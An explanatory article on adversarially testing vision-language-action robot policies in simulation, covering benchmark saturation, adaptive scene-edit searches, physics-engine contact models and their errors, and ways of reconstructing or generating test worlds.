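# Testing Robots Adversarially in Editable, Physically Accurate Virtual Worlds

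## Why robots are tested in simulation, and what changes when the tests adapt

Adversarial testing in simulation evaluates a robot by using a search procedure to alter a virtual world until the robot fails. In most robot evaluations, every robot instead attempts the same tasks in the same scenes, and the result is a percentage. The adversarial method suits robots that have to work in places their makers never saw, because for these robots it matters which conditions make them fail and how ordinary those conditions are.

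### Policies, rollouts and simulators

The tests evaluate a policy, the learned program that turns a robot's camera images, other sensor readings and instructions into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, engineers take a large pretrained model that can already process images and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs robot actions. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a VLA controls a robot. The VLA receives several camera images, readings of the robot's own state and a written instruction, and returns a short sequence of movements. The robot executes the first part of that sequence, the VLA receives new images, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or time runs out. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

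*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) defines a task as a triple (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the environment (the visual surroundings, the objects and their starting positions), and G is a success rule that returns 1 if the current state satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. At each step the policy chooses an action, and a transition rule P determines the next state from the current state and that action. The policy's score on the task is the probability that G returns 1 at some step before a time limit H.

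P is the physical world in a laboratory and software in a simulator. The software is usually a physics engine, which computes motion, contact and friction from explicit equations. Sometimes it is a video world model, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The same robot tested under the same conditions will produce somewhat different outcomes in the laboratory and the simulator, a difference called the sim-to-real gap.

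### Why hardware tests stay small

After each real rollout, a person has to put the objects back, judge the outcome and record it. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) got 14.8 rollouts an hour from a robot station this way, with four hours of human work per hundred rollouts. Their automated alternative reached 23.0 an hour with five minutes of human work per hundred, because each task starts from the arrangement the previous one left. However, this means nobody sets the starting scene, which is necessary when searching for failures.

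Simulation saves most of this time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulated test with 10,030 task variants. At 14.8 trials an hour, testing one policy once on each variant would take one real robot about 680 hours. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 80 simulated scenes at the same time on eight graphics cards.

Hardware comparisons of manipulation policies typically use only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). With so few trials, luck can substantially affect the measured success rate. NVIDIA's developer site gives the example of a 90 percent success rate over 70 rollouts, which is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 80.5 to 95.9 percent. For 27 successes in 30 trials, the same calculation gives a range of roughly 73 to 98 percent.

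Some policies are also unsafe to run on real robots. DM0, which Chen and colleagues evaluated, sent such unstable commands to real arms that people had to watch it closely or step in. In simulation, the same jitter might only lower its score. Sandhu and colleagues surrounded their robots with exclusion zones and capped their speed and force. A search for ways to make a robot fail would constantly run into such limits, and Seligmann and colleagues note that collecting failures is costly and potentially unsafe. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) lists safety, faster resets and control over the starting conditions among the advantages of testing in a simulated world.

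### What a fixed benchmark measures

A fixed benchmark is a published set of tasks and scenes, each with its own success rule. VLA developers most often use LIBERO, a simulated suite from 2023 in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. It has 40 tasks, and the protocol in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) runs each task from 50 starting states, for a total of 2,000 rollouts. The score is the share of rollouts that succeed.

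That score no longer separates policies well. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six released systems on LIBERO and got averages between 96.5 and 98.1 percent, a spread of 1.58 points. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus the same six spread over 14.62 points, and the order changed. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, first on LIBERO, fell to 73.9 percent, while π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that had come last, held 85.3. (The Xiaomi result still awaits verification.)

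A policy may also score highly because the test closely resembles its training. Zhou and colleagues point out that a LIBERO test task keeps the instruction, surroundings, objects and success rule of a training task and shifts only the starting positions, by amounts too small to see. A policy can then succeed by repeating a memorised motion. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy under test reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it still carried out the old task. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboLab* that training and testing in one simulator rewards policies for fitting that simulator's quirks. They tested π0.5 on new simulated tasks after training on real-world data, and it succeeded only 28 percent of the time.

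Pass or fail marks also make mistakes hard to diagnose. The success rate is the same whether the robot misread the instruction, misjudged a distance or dropped the object, and Wang and colleagues decline to assign causes unless someone annotates the individual rollouts. A robot can also pass despite making a mistake. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so, but also put in an orange.

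### What happened when familiar scenes changed

Fei and colleagues kept LIBERO's tasks and changed one factor at a time: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures, or noise in the camera image. They first tested ten VLAs this way, some variants of one another. The table gives success rates for four of the ten, in percent.

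| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Background changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

On the original tasks, the success rates of π0 and UniVLA are one percentage point apart, but when the arm starts in a different pose, UniVLA succeeds more than seven times as often as π0. Hardware explains part of the pattern. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT, which also has a camera on the robot's wrist, succeeded 59.7 percent of the time, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded 16.8 percent of the time.

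Rewording the instructions caused fairly small losses, apparently because the policies were often ignoring the instructions rather than understanding them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT's results on one of LIBERO's four suites hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped nearly to zero because the policies tended to keep fetching the soup.

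Some of the perturbations that the paper calls modest are large. The camera moves to as much as twice its original distance, or swings around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, which a robot with its camera bolted to a frame will never face. Much of the camera problem also came from missing training data. After further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6 to 92.8 percent success with the camera moved. With the arm starting in a different position, it improved only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent, so that weakness is harder to attribute to missing data. Two changes at once also hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict, which a test that varies one factor at a time cannot detect.

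Policies have improved a good deal since. *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5 percent on LIBERO-Plus without any training on its altered scenes, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8. The change is more abrupt on LIBERO-PRO, the perturbed version of LIBERO that Zhou and colleagues made. π0.5 averages 12.8 percent over six categories of altered tasks there. In *MARGIN*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 write control programs for all 80 tasks, and the programs succeeded in 98.2 percent of 4,000 rollouts on held-out scenes. The comparison with π0.5 is uneven because the model had first debugged each program on 15 practice scenes from the same simulator. Still, once a fixed list of perturbations is public, people can design systems to handle it.

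### Tests that adapt

An adaptive test replaces the list with a loop.

1. Build a virtual world that resembles the place where the robot will work. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes software that constructs one from a video.
2. Make a scene edit: a deliberate change to an object's shape, mass, friction, position or look, to an obstacle, or to a rule of the task.
3. Run the policy in the edited scene, preferably several times.
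4. Apply a failure criterion, the rule that decides whether a rollout failed.
5. Choose the next edit in light of the results so far, and go back to step 2.
6. Once the budget is gone, re-create the failures on the real robot.

The search procedure that chooses the edits is the adversary.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, ran the simulated part of this loop on ten LIBERO tasks. Twenty-five numbers describe each scene, including the positions of the objects, camera and light, and the colours of the table and its reflections. The adversary proposes eight scenes at a time. If a scene contradicts the instruction, for example because a bowl is no longer "next to" a plate, a repair program moves the objects just enough to fix it. The policy then attempts each scene four times, and the share of failures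 guides the next eight proposals. The adversary is also rewarded for scenes that produce unfamiliar activity inside the policy's network, which makes it less likely to return hundreds of copies of one failure.

π0.5 succeeded 98.4 percent of the time on the unaltered tasks and 38.0 percent on scenes the search had found. Zhao and colleagues also drew scenes at random around the default layout and, as in the search, kept only those in which the policy failed at least once in four attempts but not every time. π0.5 succeeded 77.4 percent of the time on these, about what one would expect from scenes where it had failed only once in four attempts. The weaker π0-FAST did worse on the random scenes (29.2 percent) than on the search's (54.8 percent), probably because small random changes already defeat it and the search was designed to find varied scenes as well as failures. None of these figures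 estimates how well a policy would perform in use, because scenes were included only if the policy had failed on them.

The hardware trials in the same work, 20 per policy and task, compared policies after they had been retrained on their successful rollouts from the altered scenes. The trials did not re-create the individual failures, so step 6 remained unresolved. *SceneAgent* (2026) describes a similar cycle of testing and retraining, in which AI agents review recordings for failures and build variant scenes to match those failures.

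Tests can also adapt without a simulator. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) picks each next test on a physical robot, varying camera viewpoint, table height and object position. It was limited to 100 trials, while Zhao and colleagues allowed 3,200 for each simulated search.

Varying scenes at random, known as domain randomization, has a longer history in robotics. It is mainly used in training. A policy that has practised under thousands of random combinations of lighting, texture and clutter has a better chance of coping with a real room, because the room is one more such combination. Domain randomization can also be used for testing. When Chen and colleagues changed backgrounds and lights and scattered up to 25 distracting objects, the score of the policy that had done best on standard scenes fell from 21.98 points to 1.57.

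In domain randomization, though, someone fixes the range of variation beforehand, and no result influences the next draw. The right range is hard to choose. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes at random near the default layout, the stronger policies rarely failed. When they drew evenly from the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed so consistently that no scene in 3,200 rollouts produced both successes and failures. An adaptive search can start near the default and move outwards as the results allow.

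Other fields tested systems by attacking them before robotics did. In security, a red team attacks an organisation's defences with permission and reports how it got in. AI developers adopted the term for attempts to make their models misbehave. Engineers who test self-driving cars use a related but more formal method called falsification. They state an exact safety requirement, such as a minimum distance to pedestrians, and search simulated traffic for a case that violates it. One such case disproves the claim that the simulated car always meets the requirement, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

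### When the simulator is at fault

The adversary is rewarded when the robot fails in the simulator. Suppose a search finds that a mug with a certain handle slides out of the gripper. The policy may grip badly, or the failure may be a false alarm, meaning that it would not happen on the real robot, because the physics engine has the friction on that handle wrong. The reward is the same either way, so the search proposes more mugs like that one.

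Simulator errors also affect fixed benchmarks, but less, because they are mixed in with many correctly simulated scenes. Suppose that in 1,000 scenes, the policy truly fails in 20 and the simulator wrongly produces a failure in another 20. A benchmark that samples the scenes evenly gives a failure rate of 4 percent instead of 2, an error many users could accept. An adversary that finds every failure returns 40 scenes, half of them false alarms. The share of false alarms is higher if the simulator's mistakes are easier to reach than the policy's, and a more powerful search does not correct this.

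Sandhu and colleagues warn that even small mismatches in physics can change a robot's behaviour, especially when it handles hinged or soft objects or makes a lot of contact. An adversary that controls mass, friction and shape can push a test into those conditions.

Zhao and colleagues use a partial safeguard, giving the adversary no reward for a scene in which all four attempts fail. This steers the search away from impossible scenes, such as one with a bowl out of the arm's reach, but it also discards solvable scenes in which the policy fails every attempt. It does not catch simulator faults that cause only some attempts to fail, or those that make a failure look like a success. If a grip that would slip in reality holds in the simulator, the rollout counts as a success, and the adversary gets no reward for returning to that scene.

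## How a physics engine computes contact, and where it departs from reality

A physics engine determines whether a simulated grip slips or holds by repeating a calculation hundreds of times per simulated second. In each repetition, called a time step, the engine uses the current positions and velocities of all the bodies to calculate what they will be a few milliseconds later. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives steps of 2 milliseconds for LIBERO and 4 milliseconds for RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. One action from the policy spans tens of these steps.

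### One time step

For a robot and the objects around it, Newton's second law takes this form:

M a + b = τ + Jᵀ f

Here a stands for the accelerations of the joints and loose objects, M for their inertia, b for gravity and the effects of rotation, and τ for the motor torques. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into their effects on the joints and objects. At the start of a step, the only unknowns are a and f.

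Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide the work roughly as follows.

1. **Free motion.** The engine ignores contact and computes the velocities that the bodies would have at the end of the step. A bottle between two fingers would start to fall.
2. **Collision detection.** The engine finds the pairs of bodies that touch or nearly touch. For each pair it computes a distance (negative if the shapes overlap), a point on each surface, and the normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the surfaces.
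3. **Contact forces.** A solver looks for forces that keep the bodies from passing through each other and that resist sliding.
4. **Integration.** With a step of length h, the new velocity is v⁺ = v + h M⁻¹(τ − b + Jᵀ f), and the new position is q⁺ = q + h v⁺.

Errors can arise before the contact solver runs, and a better solver cannot fix them. GJK, the usual algorithm for measuring distance, works on convex shapes, which have no hollows, so software often cuts a mug or a basket into convex pieces first. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct information in every test case.

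### The two laws of contact

The first law is non-penetration, also called the Signorini condition. If d is the distance between two bodies and fₙ the force along the normal, then:

d ≥ 0, fₙ ≥ 0, and d × fₙ = 0

Bodies cannot overlap, they can push but not pull, and they exert no force across a gap.

The second is Coulomb's friction limit:

|fₜ| ≤ μ fₙ

Friction along the surface, fₜ, can be at most the normal force times the friction coefficient μ. The contact sticks while friction is below this limit. When it slides, friction equals the limit and opposes the motion. In three dimensions, the permitted contact forces fill a cone around the surface normal.

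These laws are short but hard to solve. Whether a contact sticks, slides or separates depends on its velocity at the end of the step, which depends on forces the solver has not yet computed, and each contact affects the others. The forces may also not be unique. For example, four rigid legs can share a table's weight in infinitely many ways without changing its motion. According to the *Computation* chapter of the documentation for the MuJoCo physics engine, the standard hard-contact formulation with friction is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Engines therefore solve a simplified version of the problem.

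### What engines give up

A common shortcut replaces the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid, which makes the friction limit depend on direction. In *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), the pyramid made a simulated cube drift sideways after it was launched straight along a plane. MuJoCo's optional pyramid fits inside the cone, so a friction coefficient of 0.40 falls to an effective 0.40/√2, or about 0.28, in directions halfway between two of the pyramid's edges. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes the directional effect in that engine as slight and notes that more sides would reduce it but require more computation.

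MuJoCo also relaxes the first law, to treat contact as a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve reliably. As a result, a sliding contact can push and separate at the same time, so the sliding object hovers slightly above the surface. Le Lidec and colleagues give the hover height as the time step multiplied by the friction coefficient and the sliding speed. With a time step of 2 milliseconds, a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a speed of half a metre per second, the height is 0.4 millimetres. It shrinks with the time step and disappears when the sliding stops.

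A third change is to soften the contact. MuJoCo lets bodies sink slightly into each other and pushes them apart over a time constant, 20 milliseconds by default. Softness also determines how the four table legs share the weight. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo's setting is a numerical trick with no physical justification, and that it also softens friction, so a contact that should stick can move. MuJoCo's developers defend soft contact in general by pointing out that all real materials deform, and that the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft by design. Both points can hold, because soft contact is realistic if someone has matched it to the material, but the default values match no particular material.

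Few people check how well simulated contact matches real contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for controlling robot hands, notes that the softness someone chose determines how far a finger sinks into an object. None of the papers that reported this depth had measured it in the physics that produced the motion.

Finally, a solver may stop before the contact forces have settled. Many engines correct one contact at a time and pass over the whole set repeatedly. When Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a one-gram cube, solvers of this kind reached their limit on passes too early and produced unrealistic motion. Accuracy improved as the two masses became more similar. A kitchen wouldn't contain such an extreme stack, but an adversary that controls mass can move a scene some way towards it.

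### The engines in use in late 2026

LIBERO runs on MuJoCo. Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, usually uses PhysX, the company's own engine. RoboTwin is built on the simulator SAPIEN, which also uses PhysX. Newton and Genesis each combine several solvers.

| Engine | Contact between rigid bodies | Soft objects and liquids |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Soft; one convex problem; round cone or pyramid | Deformable bodies; a surrounding fluid acts only as a force |
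| PhysX in Isaac Sim | Hard; repeated passes; always a pyramid | Cloth and fluids |
| SAPIEN | As in PhysX | Mainly for rigid objects with joints, such as drawers |
| Newton | Choice of solver, chiefly a GPU version of MuJoCo | Separate solvers for cloth, soft bodies and granular material |
| Genesis | Adjustable softness; a pyramid | Separate solvers for soft bodies and liquids |

The entries for Newton and Genesis are based on Newton's list of solvers and Genesis' *Physics Engine* and *Rigid constraint model*. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes PhysX's cloth and fluids and SAPIEN's focus on jointed objects. An engine can support a material before that support is ready for use in testing. For example, Newton's solver for cloth and soft bodies is still experimental in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-learning software, according to Isaac Lab's *Newton Backend*.

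The same parameter values can also produce different contact behaviour in different engines. PhysX merges friction across neighbouring contacts, and Isaac Lab's *Solver Comparison* warns that a task tuned for PhysX can feel "grippier" than the same task in MuJoCo's GPU version at the same friction coefficient. Users who switch from PhysX to MuJoCo should expect to raise the coefficient. A friction coefficient measured in the laboratory therefore does not by itself determine how well the simulated object grips. PhysX also suppresses bounces below about 0.5 metres per second by default, while MuJoCo's GPU version has no such threshold.

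Speed comes largely from running many scenes in parallel. *Isaac Lab* (2025) attributes much of the gain to keeping both the physics and the policy on the graphics card, which avoids copying data back and forth. Shortening the time step slows the simulation, since halving it doubles the number of steps. A single ranking of engines by speed would mean little, because speed depends on the number of contacts and the accuracy required. Sun and colleagues observe that the fastest platforms often simplify contact, while Isaac Sim needs considerably more computation.

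Running simulations in parallel can also cause crashes or dropped contacts. PhysX reserves memory for contacts when the simulation starts, and Isaac Lab's documentation warns that either problem can occur if the reserve is too small. An adversary that adds clutter could create more contacts than the reserve can hold. A crash is obvious, but a dropped contact may let one object pass through another, and the test would record only that the policy failed.

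Some properties can change during a rollout. Zhou and colleagues altered an object's mass and the number of solver passes partway through RoboTwin episodes, and their software can also change the time constant of MuJoCo's contacts. In Newton, a program can update masses, inertias and joint settings, but it must then notify the solver. An edit can also have no effect and give no warning. In the forum post *Physics Material Restitution in Newton Physics in 6.0.1*, an Isaac Sim user set a ball's bounciness to the maximum under Newton and dropped it from one metre. It barely bounced, although changes to friction worked. So before a search begins, it is worth confirming that each type of edit has a visible effect.

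Newton can replace PhysX without changes to the scene files, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Backend*, so the same test can be run in both engines. A failure that appears in only one of them may be an artifact of that engine. Agreement doesn't prove that a failure is real, because both engines may be using the same wrong mass or shape.

### Comparisons with measured motion

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tested the contact models in MuJoCo, Drake and Bullet against recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The researchers started each simulated cube from the measured position and velocity and compared the rest of its path with the recording. An optimiser tuned friction, stiffness and damping in each engine to reproduce the tosses as closely as possible. The errors below remained after tuning.

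| Engine | Average position error, % of cube width | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |

Acosta and colleagues also measured the coefficient of friction directly, by tilting the surface, and got 0.18. None of the engines did best with that value. The fitted coefficient partly makes up for other faults in the contact model, so a simulated path can be realistic even when the friction is wrong, and correcting the friction can make the path less realistic.

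An average also doesn't show what happened in individual tosses. Drake and Bullet produced too little bounce, which usually made little difference. But occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and it settled on a different face. Those tosses give the wrong result in a test that measures only which side ends up on top.

The second data set came from 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues fed the measured motor torques into MuJoCo and Drake and compared the simulated and real motion over 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines reproduced the vertical speed of the pelvis well. But when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, it twisted more in simulation than in reality, perhaps because real soles touch the ground over an area, which resists twisting, while the simulated feet touched it only at points. Friction could not be estimated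 from the data because the feet hardly slid.

Acosta and colleagues tested these engines as they were in 2021, and their study has no figures for PhysX. They tried Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator built on PhysX, but could not adjust its contact softness at the time and found it quite inaccurate on the cube data.

Impacts are easier to study with a tossed cube than with a controlled arm, because the arm's controller reacts during the impact and the velocities afterwards reflect both the collision and the correction. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) addresses this by planning the arm's motion with the simulated jump in velocity, then measuring how much the controller has to correct the arm to follow the plan. If the predicted jump is right, the corrections should be small.

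### Contacts that do not exist

Zhou and colleagues looked for engine errors in ordinary benchmark runs. Their tool, SimuGuard, records every physics step and flags an object when contact sets it moving faster than the robot or gravity could. It can also replay an episode with only one setting changed.

In one RoboTwin episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within a single step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it, and it flew out. The benchmark counted the episode as a failure. PhysX had wrongly calculated that the can was deep inside the basket's wall, and then removed the overlap in one step. The version of PhysX in RoboTwin mishandles very small triangles, and thin walls contain many of them. Across 99 such events, the calculated overlap was typically about 21 millimetres, but in the cases that Zhou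 and colleagues traced, the two shapes were typically 15 millimetres apart.

To compare engines, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, without a robot. PhysX threw the can out in 91 percent of these positions, compared with 5 percent for MuJoCo, which removes the same overlap more gently. Making the can ten times heavier hardly changed the result in PhysX. A gentler response therefore hides the fault, while correcting the triangle threshold removes it. After that correction, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on five container tasks, up from 89.

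The errors were concentrated in those five tasks, where 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures contained a false ejection or a similar event, compared with 12 of 146 on the other 45 tasks. They change the average score over the whole benchmark by only a couple of points, but an adversary could repeatedly choose thin-walled baskets.

Some of the errors helped the policy. Nineteen successful rollouts on the five tasks also contained such an event. When Zhou and colleagues replayed them with a limit on how fast PhysX could separate the can or bowl from its surroundings, ten failed. In RoboLab, which also runs on PhysX, they found objects that stuck to an open gripper or passed through it.

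SimuGuard does not resolve these cases automatically, since fewer than a third of the flags that people checked on RoboLab and the similar benchmark RoboDojo were real errors. Recording also adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds to each step in SAPIEN, so for a large search it may be more practical to replay only the failures the adversary returns.

### A bottle near the limit

Even an engine without such faults can give the wrong verdict if a grasp is close to slipping. Suppose that two fingers press a 0.5 kg bottle from opposite sides with 10 newtons each. Each finger can supply friction of at most μ × 10 newtons, so the grasp holds if:

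2 × μ × 10 N ≥ 0.5 kg × 9.81 m/s²

This requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.245. If a scene edit raises the mass to 0.8 kg, the minimum becomes 0.392.

With the friction coefficient set to 0.40, the simulated fingers can support 8.00 newtons. The bottle weighs 7.85 newtons, so the grasp just holds. The simulator records a success, and the search moves on. If the true coefficient is 0.38, the real fingers can support only 7.60 newtons. The bottle then accelerates downwards at about 0.3 metres per second squared and slides 10 centimetres in 0.8 seconds.

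The opposite error produces false alarms. Suppose the true coefficient is still 0.38 but the simulator uses 0.36. The simulated bottle slips above 0.734 kg and the real one above 0.775 kg. If a tester draws masses evenly between 0.3 and 1.0 kg, about 6 percent fall between those limits, and the simulator wrongly predicts a slip for them. An adversary looking for the smallest increase in mass that causes a failure will stop just above 0.734 kg, so it will return a false alarm every time.

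Searching for the smallest edit that makes a robot fail is a natural choice, because a failure after a tiny change looks worse than one after a huge change. Other objectives can also favor small edits. For example, Zhao and colleagues give no reward for scenes in which failure is certain.

In the bottle example, an error of 0.02 in the friction coefficient changes the outcome. In the cube experiment, the best-fitting coefficients differed from the measured one by 0.04 to 0.18. Those values came from tosses, so they do not predict the error for a grasp, but they suggest that accuracy to within 0.02 is hard to achieve.

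Two simple point contacts cannot stop a bottle from rotating about the line between the fingers. A bottle held off-centre may therefore swing in simulation, even though broad rubber pads would keep it still in reality. MuJoCo has an optional friction term that resists this rotation, and its documentation recommends the term for soft fingers because it can make simulated grasps much more stable. The result of a test of off-centre grips could depend on whether this term is enabled.

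### What "physically accurate" can mean

The cube and Cassie experiments rank the engines differently. MuJoCo was the least accurate of three engines on the cube but had a lower overall error than Drake on Cassie's landings, though the two models of the robot also differed slightly. Both engines predicted how fast the pelvis would slow down better than how the robot would twist. "Physically accurate" therefore needs to be qualified by task, quantity and range of conditions. The claim that a tuned Drake model predicts the position of this acrylic cube on this table to within 1.35 centimetres on average can be checked, but it does not extend to a rubber fingertip on a wet bottle. Every scene edit moves the test further from the measured conditions.

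Shortening the time step helps distinguish errors in solving the equations from errors in the equations themselves. If a failure disappears when the step is halved, the original calculation was probably too coarse. If it remains, the engine may be accurately solving equations that are wrong. Acosta and colleagues found that steps shorter than about 0.7 milliseconds did not bring any of the three engines closer to the real cube's motion.

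For the bottle, a tester can turn uncertainty about friction into a range of masses. Suppose measurements put the true coefficient between 0.36 and 0.42. If each finger presses with 10 newtons, the heaviest bottle the robot can hold weighs between 0.73 and 0.86 kg. If the rest of the model is right, a bottle lighter than 0.73 kg will stay in the grip and one heavier than 0.86 kg will slip, whichever coefficient in the range is correct. Between those masses, the simulated result depends on the coefficient entered, and only a trial with the real bottle can show whether it will slip.

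## Building the test world and editing it

A scene file defines the test world. For each object, such as the bottle, it gives a visible shape for the cameras, a simpler collision shape for calculating contact, a mass, an inertia, a friction coefficient and a starting position. Drawers and doors also need joints. A tester can write the file by hand, reconstruct a real place from video or scans, or have software generate a scene from a description.

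Writing by hand gives the most control, because the author can weigh the real bottle and enter the result. It is also slow, so hand-built collections tend to stay small. *EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a policy trained on three hand-built scenes succeeded 96.7 percent of the time in those scenes and 36.0 percent in software-generated scenes. Defects in the generated scenes may explain part of the drop, but three scenes are also a narrow sample of the places where a robot might work.

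### Reconstructing a real place

Reconstruction suits a tester who knows where the robot will be used. The software in *SimFoundry* needs only an ordinary video. It picks one frame and estimates how far away each point is. A vision-language model lists the objects, and the software cuts them out one at a time, filling in what lies behind each. Another model turns each cut-out into a 3D shape, including the sides hidden from the camera. The software then fits the shapes to the scene, adds joints to drawers and cabinets, and divides each shape into convex pieces for the collision calculation. The vision-language model estimates mass and friction. Finally, the software loads everything into the physics engine PyBullet and separates objects that overlap.

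This takes about five minutes per object. On 12 scenes, the shapes got F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.92, where 1 means no missing or extra surface. Three minutes of manual tuning per object raised the scores to between 0.93 and 0.99. The scores measure only shape, and the model estimated mass and friction from pictures. Success rates in these scenes track those of real robots well, but near the boundary between success and failure, a small error in friction can change the outcome, as with the bottle. A tester who plans to vary mass or friction should therefore measure both and replace the model's estimates. The software handles only tabletop scenes.

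*Building Worlds That Train Robots* (World Labs, 2026) describes how SceniX, a simulation company that joined World Labs in July 2026, compares its physics with reality. Engineers reconstruct a task, then play the same recorded arm commands in the simulator and on the real robot. The robot does not react to its cameras during the replay, so a policy cannot hide differences by correcting for them. The examples include plugging in cables and packing a box with two arms, which are hard to simulate. World Labs chose the examples itself and shows matching videos, but gives no position errors or stability figures. Some policies trained only in these worlds ran on real robots for an hour without help. That suggests the physics is close to reality in the conditions where the robot normally works, but an adversary would search for failures outside those conditions.

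A "digital twin", a virtual copy of a real place, may have no simulated physics. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) describes one that takes about 20 minutes to make from 100 photographs. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many coloured, translucent blobs. The blobs produce realistic camera images but have no solid surface for a gripper to touch, and *TAIL-Safe* leaves contact and friction to the real robot. Such a twin can test how a policy responds to camera images, but not whether a grip holds.

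### Generating a world from a description

World Labs' Marble generates a whole 3D scene from text or images. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, the company announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker AMD and released its next world model, Atlas, in November.

Marble's scenes are Gaussian splats in which all the objects are fused together, so a tester cannot move a cup. *WorldAct* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates the objects. A vision-language model names those a robot could handle, and other models cut them out, fill the holes left behind, and regenerate each object as a separate solid. In six Marble scenes, the method recovered 78.8 percent of the objects people marked as usable. The rest stayed part of the background, so a robot could not lift them.

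Hu and colleagues also tested grasping. A policy trained on LIBERO failed in all ten attempts at a cup and all ten at a thin bottle. A scripted controller grasped each object successfully 24 times, so both objects could be grasped. After further training on 20 of those grasps per object, the policies picked up the cup ten times out of ten and the bottle seven times. The user again sets mass and friction by hand rather than measuring them. The method covers only rigid objects, and the paper reports no stability test.

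World Labs describes a compromise in which the company Lightwheel puts its own simulation-ready objects into Marble scenes. The robot can then handle carefully prepared objects, while the generated scene supplies the surroundings.

EmbodiedGen V2 builds a scene around a task. A language model lists the objects that the task requires and how they relate to each other. The software generates each object, uses a vision-language model to estimate its size, mass and friction, places the objects, and lets them settle under gravity. Wang and colleagues had a simulated arm grasp 200 generated objects from above, at four angles each, and it lifted them in 98.6 percent of trials. A test with a stricter definition of "graspable" also disturbed the object after lifting and rejected any grasp that slipped by more than 5 centimetres or 30 degrees. Of the objects that reached this test, 72.5 percent passed,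 including some that were counted as passes because a gripper could not be expected to lift them. People who inspected 150 complete worlds found 83.3 percent usable without changes. The others mostly had objects of the wrong size, damaged shapes or bad starting positions.

*A Task-Driven Simulation Generation Platform for Embodied Learning and Evaluation* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) presents EmbodiedStudio, in which a coding agent writes a scene, runs it in the simulator and repairs what goes wrong. Zhao and Yang compared it with five other generators on 50 requests, such as storing stationery in a drawer. A language model judged how many of the task's physical requirements each scene met, for example that the drawer opened and had enough room. They also ran each scene under gravity for five seconds without a robot. An object passed if it never moved more than 1 centimetre (up to 2 for large objects)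 or turned more than about 6 degrees.

| Generator | Task requirements met, % | Objects that stayed in place, % |
|---|---|---|
| EmbodiedStudio | 98.4 | 79.8 |
| SceneSmith | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| SAGE | 44.8 | 62.7 |
| LayoutVLM | 22.9 | 43.6 |
| Holodeck | 11.4 | 60.8 |
| EmbodiedGen V2 | 4.2 | 72.7 |

EmbodiedGen V2's 4.2 percent is far below the 83.3 percent its developers reported. This is probably because Zhao and Yang ran its room generator, which produces backgrounds, while the higher figure comes from the part of the software that starts with a task.

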